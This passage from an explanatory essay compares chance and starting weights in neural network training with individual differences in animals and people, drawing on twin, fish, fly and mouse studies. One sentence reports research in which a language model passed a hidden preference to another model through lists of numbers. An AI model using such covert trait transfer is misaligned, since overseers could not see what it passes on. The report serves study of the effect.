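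| Which units or voxels respond | Fine patterns differ until researchers align them | Many single units have no close counterpart | Multiple solutions |
| Broad relations between items | Groups with the same colour vision match without labels | Distances between categories largely agree | Convergence |
| Relations between similar items | Stable personal differences alongside a shared pattern | Distances between single images agree much less | Some of each |

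The two middle columns are not equivalent, because people also differ in their genes and experience. Their resemblance is a reason to ask whether chance also makes brains differ, but it doesn't show that chance has this effect.

### What a brain starts with

A newborn's brain already has regions, layers, long-distance connections and some working abilities, so it is not a set of random weights. But the genome is too small to specify the strength of every synapse. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits of information. Even if all 6 billion bits described wiring, there would be only one bit for about every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

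Genes must therefore supply rules for building a brain. Rules can produce very regular results. For example, the wiring of a fly's brain is much the same from one fly to the next. But a rule such as "connect to some nearby cells of this type" leaves the exact connections to chance as the brain grows, so a brain's starting point is partly inherited and partly random.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated how evolution might shape the inherited part. Each generation went through three steps:

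1. Every network in the population trained briefly on a task by gradient descent.
2. The researchers scored the networks on how well they did after this training.
3. The best networks had offspring, which inherited their parent's weights from *before* training, with small random changes.

No network inherited anything its parent had learned, so selection favoured starting weights that helped a network learn. On a task of learning the attributes of plants and animals, a network without this evolutionary history needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data. After 4,000 simulated generations, a network needed 148. Its loss before training was no lower than in the first generation, so evolution had made learning faster without improving performance before training.

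Evolution also changed the order of learning. Ordinary networks first separated plants from animals and later birds from fish. The evolved networks learned these distinctions at about the same time. In its assessment, the journal eLife called the work useful but its evidence incomplete, and said it was unclear how much the models differ from earlier ones.

Midler and Vazquez measured how fast the networks learned, but not whether they ended with similar solutions. Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that they might, since earlier training usually made it harder for a small disturbance to make two copies of an image network reach different solutions. If evolution affects brains in a similar way, two people would begin much closer together than two networks with random weights, and chance would determine smaller differences between them. The comparison with evolution is a conjecture, and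 earlier training did not always have this effect in language models.

### Individuality without different genes

Researchers study the effects of chance on animals by keeping genes and surroundings as constant as they can and looking for the differences that remain. Klaus Gärtner reviewed thirty years of such efforts with laboratory mice and rats in *A third component causing random variability beside environment and genotype* (1990). Animals from inbred strains are almost genetically identical, yet standardising their housing hardly reduced the variation in traits such as body weight. Gärtner attributed only 20 to 30 per cent of this variation to the environment and the remaining 70 to 80 per cent to random events very early in development. These figures are for physical traits and might not apply to behaviour.

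In *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013), Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues put 40 inbred mice into one large enclosure full of things to explore and tracked their movements for about three months. The mice became less alike as they grew older. Those that came to roam more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. But mice in the same enclosure can have different experiences. A mouse that happens to explore a little more on the first day meets more things, which may lead it to explore more on the next. The experiment shows that individuality can grow without genetic differences, but it doesn't separate the effects of early chance from those of the experiences that follow.

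Experiments on the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning itself, come closer to doing so. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf raised newborn clones alone in nearly identical tanks, and the fish still developed consistent differences in behaviour (*Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, 2017). Clones that spent time with companions before being tested varied no more than those that had grown up alone.

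Laskowski and colleagues later filmed cloned mollies continuously for their first ten weeks, in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022). The fish already differed on their first day, and those differences predicted their behaviour ten weeks later and grew with time. Experience after birth can't explain differences present on the first day. Chance in the growth of the brain might explain them, but so might other causes, such as mothers supplying some eggs with more food than others.

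Only the experiments on flies trace a behaviour to a specific chance difference in wiring. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, studied a group of visual neurons that connect slightly differently on the left and right sides of the brain. This asymmetry varies from fly to fly and is not inherited. Flies with more asymmetric wiring were better at keeping their course towards a visible object. Silencing the neurons removed this correlation, and making the wiring more asymmetric improved the flies' orientation.

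This is the closest biological parallel to changing a network's seed, because a random difference present before any visual experience caused a lasting difference in behaviour. But some flies were better at the task than others, so this is not a case of two equally good solutions. The less asymmetric flies may have an advantage elsewhere, but this experiment did not show one.

In people, too, differences may increase with age. In *Precision functional mapping reveals less inter-individual variability in the child vs. adult*, Demeter, Feigelis and colleagues (2025) scanned 12 children aged 8 to 11 at rest, for several hours each, to map which parts of the cortex rise and fall in activity together. The children had the same main networks in broadly the same places, with the most variation in regions that combine many kinds of information. The researchers also mapped where each child differed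 most from a group average. When they split a child's data in half, the two maps overlapped by 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for maps from different children.

The children's brains differed less from one another than adults' brains did in an earlier study, much as Mehrer and colleagues' image networks were most alike early in training. The researchers compared two small groups of people and did not follow the same children into adulthood. If the result holds, growing up does not simply move every brain towards one adult pattern.

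### What twins can and cannot show

Nobody can raise cloned children in identical rooms, so the human evidence about chance comes mostly from twins. The standard method divides the variation in a trait into three parts: genes, the *shared environment* that makes twins in one family alike, and the *non-shared environment*, which is everything else. Identical twins who grow up together have almost the same genes and the same shared environment. The non-shared part is therefore whatever keeps their correlation below 1:

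non-shared part = 1 − correlation between identical twins

*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) covered nearly 18,000 traits. The average correlation between identical twins was about 0.64, which leaves about 36 per cent of the variation to the non-shared environment.

The name is misleading, because that 36 per cent includes measurement error. Suppose people who take a personality test twice get scores that correlate at 0.85. Then 15 per cent of the variation in scores is error, and only 21 per cent comes from real differences between the twins. Researchers can separate error from real differences by testing each twin several times or checking whether a difference lasts for years.

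Even a real and lasting difference between identical twins has several possible causes. One twin may have been ill, had a better teacher, made different friends or received less blood in the womb. Or their brains may have been wired slightly differently by chance, like those of the flies. We can't separate these causes using a twin correlation. Two networks can share everything except their starting weights, but identical twins differ in both their starting point and their experience. Early differences can also influence which experiences a child has later, so the effects of starting point and experience may be mixed from the beginning.

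## Where does the analogy between training and minds break down?

The comparison between training and minds fails in other ways besides the difference between twins and seeds. Engineers give a network one loss and a fixed set of examples, stop its training at some point, and usually keep it apart from other networks, none of which is true of a person's life.

### Whose loss?

Two solutions can be equally good only on a common scale. A network's loss provides that scale, but a person has many goals, which change with age and circumstances.

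Two people who work in different ways may each have found the best solution for their own goals, in which case neither is stuck in a local optimum. Suppose a person's loss is a weighted average of errors and effort, with weight w on errors and 1 − w on effort. One way of working scores 2 for errors and 6 for effort, so its loss is 6 − 4w. Another scores 5 for errors and 2 for effort, so its loss is 2 + 3w. The two losses are equal only when w is 4/7. The first way is better for people who put more weight than that on errors, and the second is better for people who put less.

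Bengio defends the idea of a single loss by arguing that one brain makes all the decisions, so it must somehow trade its goals off against one another. That makes a single loss possible, but it doesn't establish how much weight each goal gets or whether two people weight their goals the same way. Bengio also concedes that an objective based on survival keeps changing.

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) keep the idea that the brain optimises, but propose that it has many losses rather than one. These losses differ between brain areas and change as a child develops. An area that recognises faces, for example, might first learn to detect two dots above a line, and later to tell expressions apart. Because almost any process can be described as optimisation, as physicists do with the laws of nature, they make the more specific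 claim that the brain can work out how each neuron should change to improve an overall result, and can set which result to aim for.

Several losses don't always combine into one landscape. Suppose one part of a brain adjusts a number u to lower the product uv, while another part adjusts v to lower −uv. If both take very small steps, (u, v) moves in a circle. This path can't be a descent on any landscape, because a path that always goes downhill never returns to its starting point.

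In practice, an experimenter can choose a measure and call two learners equally good by it, but the result depends on the measure. When Liebana and colleagues trained mice, in the first days their choices were no better than guessing, but they responded faster and so earned more water per minute. They had therefore improved in rate of reward but not in accuracy. The network that best explained the whole experiment minimised three losses at once.

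### Different lives

Two people with different experiences have different loss landscapes. Even if each landscape had only one valley, the two people would still end up in different places. Mehrer and colleagues found that training their networks on new images mattered about as much as giving them a new random start, so different experience could explain many of the differences that writers attribute to different optima.

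Researchers can separate the two causes in networks by combining each starting point with several streams of data. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed in starting weights and data order, and their final losses were all within 5 per cent of one another. The researchers then trained every network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. During this training, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, the networks' best scores ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

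For ten of the runs, Yang and Park combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. Success depended on the combination of the two. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found a similar overlap in networks that generate images. They varied one source of chance at a time and compared the spread in quality scores between runs with the spread when every source varied. The standard deviation was 67 per cent as large when only the starting weights varied, 51 per cent when only the data order did, and 77 per cent when only the random noise added during training did. Squaring these figures gives shares of the variance, which add up to about 130 per cent. Because the effects overlap, we can't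 say what share of a difference between runs is due to the starting weights alone.

Whether starting weights or data order matters more also depends on what is measured. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two had equal influence on how networks handled unfamiliar inputs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may matter somewhat more for how much each type of text contributes at each stage of training. All these experiments varied the order of the training examples but not their content. People's experiences differ in content too, so experience probably plays a larger role in people than data order did in these networks.

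An animal experiment could separate the effects of starting point and experience by measuring the starting point before training. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, showed untrained mice striped patterns, with no rewards and no wheel to turn. In one brain region, dopamine already responded to patterns on the opposite side of the screen. Mice with stronger responses later relied more on patterns on that side. Stimulating the dopamine fibres there also improved performance on that side, which suggests that the signal contributed to the difference. But the early response may have come partly from the mice's experience before the experiment.

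A fuller experiment would have three steps:

1. Measure these early responses in many animals that are almost genetically identical.
2. Prepare several fixed sequences of pictures and rewards, and give each sequence to a group that includes animals with strong and weak early responses. The rewards must not depend on what an animal does, or the animals would create different experiences for themselves.
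3. Show all the animals the same new pictures on two separate days, and compare their representational geometries.

If experience matters most, animals that had the same sequence should be more alike than animals that had different ones. If the starting point matters most, animals with the same sequence should still differ, and the early measurements should predict how. If the combination matters, as Yang and Park found, the early measurements should predict the outcome under some sequences but not others. Researchers can retrain a network from the same starting point, but they can't raise the same animal twice, so they would miss any part of the animal's starting point that they had not measured.

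### Learning without an end

A training run ends when the engineer stops it, but as Astral Codex Ten points out, people never reach an age when they stop learning and only use what they have already learned. Bengio's theory allows for this, because he expects a learner to keep drifting around a minimum and thinks a lifetime may be too short to get very close to one.

Networks that train for a very long time can also stop changing because they lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Juliani, Safron and Kanai liken this to over-canalized training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly trained language models on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, training on the other languages helped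 most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at learning it. The decline began after the first cycle in a model with 5 million weights and after the seventh in one with 83 million. According to the formula that best fitted the results, doubling a model's size makes the decline start about 1.8 times later.

The decline was small enough that differences between the languages sometimes hid it. It also appeared in the three small models that the researchers trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so it can occur without a changing world.

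Sudden change can make the problem much worse. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels. After 50 replacements, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100 per cent to chance. When each set of labels changed into the next in small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Liu and Mou argue that a sudden change moves the landscape and leaves the network in a poor local minimum, while a gradual change lets the network follow its valley as it moves.

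Other evidence suggests that a network with this problem need not be in a poor minimum. In the networks that *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) examined, the loss fell more slowly but did not level off at a higher value. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves that networks can also be trapped. For example, ordinary gradient descent can never separate two hidden units that have become exact copies. A slow network, unlike a trapped one, may only need more time or larger steps. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore many of the conditions for learning new features.

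A person who keeps an old habit in a new situation may be adapting slowly rather than stuck in a local optimum. We can still say that two people have settled into different ways of thinking if we specify the period. A reasonable standard would be that each person's thinking changes less over that period than it differs from the other's.

### Learners who talk to one another

Varying the random seed is most useful for studying chance when the training runs are independent. People teach, imitate and argue with one another, so they are not independent, and Bengio's theory depends on these interactions.

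It is less clear that imitation makes people's representations alike. Yang and Park took two networks that had done badly on the mixed-region questions and trained them to copy a successful one. When they copied its hidden activity, their later scores rose to 28 and 27 per cent. When they copied its outputs, they matched its predictions more closely but still scored only about 7 per cent on the new task. People can copy only what others say and do, so they could come to talk alike while representing things differently. But the networks copied outputs on ordinary training text, whereas a good teacher chooses examples that expose a pupil's mistake. In Gülçehre and Bengio's experiment, hints about the shapes in each image did change what a network learned.

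Outputs can also carry traits that aren't apparent in them, as when one language model passed on its strong preference for cats through lists of numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that such transfer requires neither a shared starting point nor LoRA, and that traits could pass even between models that differed in training data, size or design.

Communication can also push people apart. Suppose four people answer a question with the numbers 0, 2, 8 and 10. If everyone moves to the average of the whole group, they all end at 5. If each person averages only the answers within 3 points of their own, two of them end at 1 and the other two at 9. The gap between the closest members of the two camps grows from 6 to 8. The same starting differences can lead to agreement or to two camps, depending on who listens to whom.

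If a thousand independent training runs reach only two solutions, the task probably has few solutions that training reaches easily. The same inference is weaker for a thousand people who hold only two views, because they may have learned those views from one another.

### Hills in too few dimensions

Bengio illustrates the landscape with a ball on a curve, and notes that the single horizontal axis stands for about 100 trillion synapses. The drawing makes some things look impossible that are easy with more dimensions. On a curve, a ball in one valley can reach the next only by climbing the hill between them. Now take a landscape with two weights, x and y, and the loss

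(x² + y² − 1)²

Along the line y = 0, this loss has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hill of height 1 between them. But the loss is 0 everywhere on the circle of radius 1, so one can go around the hill from one valley to the other without climbing.

Distances are misleading too. Distance in a landscape is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. If each of 100 trillion weights changes by a millionth, the distance is 10, whereas changing a single weight by 1 gives a distance of only 1. Changes too small to notice in any single synapse can therefore move a brain further, when they occur across all its synapses, than a large change in one synapse.

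Escape may still be hard, because a learner may not find the path, and saddle points can slow the learner down. The drawing accurately shows one slice through the landscape, but there may be a level path outside that slice, so the drawing can't support the common advice that people have to get worse before they can get better.

### A theory that fits opposite diagnoses

Juliani, Safron and Kanai treat autism as underfitting, while other researchers treat it as overfitting. Scott Alexander worries that one can make a case for both. In Juliani, Safron and Kanai's model, each of the two landscapes can have too much, too little or a normal amount of canalization, which gives nine possible profiles. Every patient will fit one of them, so the model predicts nothing until someone says in advance which profile a disorder has and how to measure it.

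Alexander also has doubts about the general factor behind mental disorders, which canalization was meant to explain. He found a paper reporting a similar factor for physical disease that correlates with the mental one. The finding made him suspect the statistical method that produces such factors.

He defends loose analogies on the grounds that they have often helped. People compared the mind to clockwork, then to a telephone switchboard, then to a computer. None was exactly right, but he argues that each improved on the last. That is a good reason to use the network analogy as a source of ideas, though not to accept any particular explanation based on it.

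A version that could be wrong would have to state several things before anyone collected data:

- what a position in the landscape is, and how to work out a person's position from measurements
- what the height is, in units that someone can measure
- how large a step the person can take, and how quickly
- which better position the person could reach
- which result would count against the theory.

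Researchers could teach autistic people to sort dot patterns into two invented families, then test them on new patterns from each family. If autism resembles overfitting, they should score high on the old patterns and much lower on the new ones, perhaps 95 and 65 per cent. If it resembles underfitting, they should get mediocre scores on both, perhaps 70 per cent. If the two sides agreed on the task and the predicted figures beforehand, the results would contradict at least one side's prediction.

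Liebana and colleagues' model of the mice comes close to this standard because they wrote down its inputs, weights and losses, which let them show that some versions fail. For example, a version with only one layer of weights didn't reproduce the learning pattern of the mice that learned about only one side.

### A weaker claim: underdetermination

Most of these objections are to the idea that a mind settles in a local optimum. A weaker claim, which doesn't depend on that idea, is that a person's tasks and experience *underdetermine* how that person represents the world. Two learners could have the same experience and do a task equally well, by a stated measure, and still represent the task differently. This claim doesn't require either learner to be stuck or to have finished learning, or anyone to know what the brain optimises or what its optimisation landscape looks like.

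The claim would be trivial for weights, but it is informative for representations because the amount of freedom a task leaves them varies and researchers can measure it. Mehrer and colleagues' networks, for example, had much more freedom in arranging single images than in arranging categories.

If two learners differ only because their experience left something open, more experience of the right kind should bring them together. For example, if two people disagree about whether a penguin or a whale is more like a finch, learning a skill that depends on the answer should move their judgements closer. If they are instead stuck in separate optima, the difference should remain after the training.

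Yang and Park's results suggest that a difference can arise because the data leave a question open, then persist after new data could settle it. In one experiment, the training data never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Each network learned two separate maps, and almost nothing in the data determined how they should fit together. The researchers then trained the networks on the missing relations. The two maps smeared into each other but did not merge, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold for success on the mixed-region questions. Only 62 of the 278 ordinary networks had passed it, but at that rate 25 failures in a row would be very unlikely.
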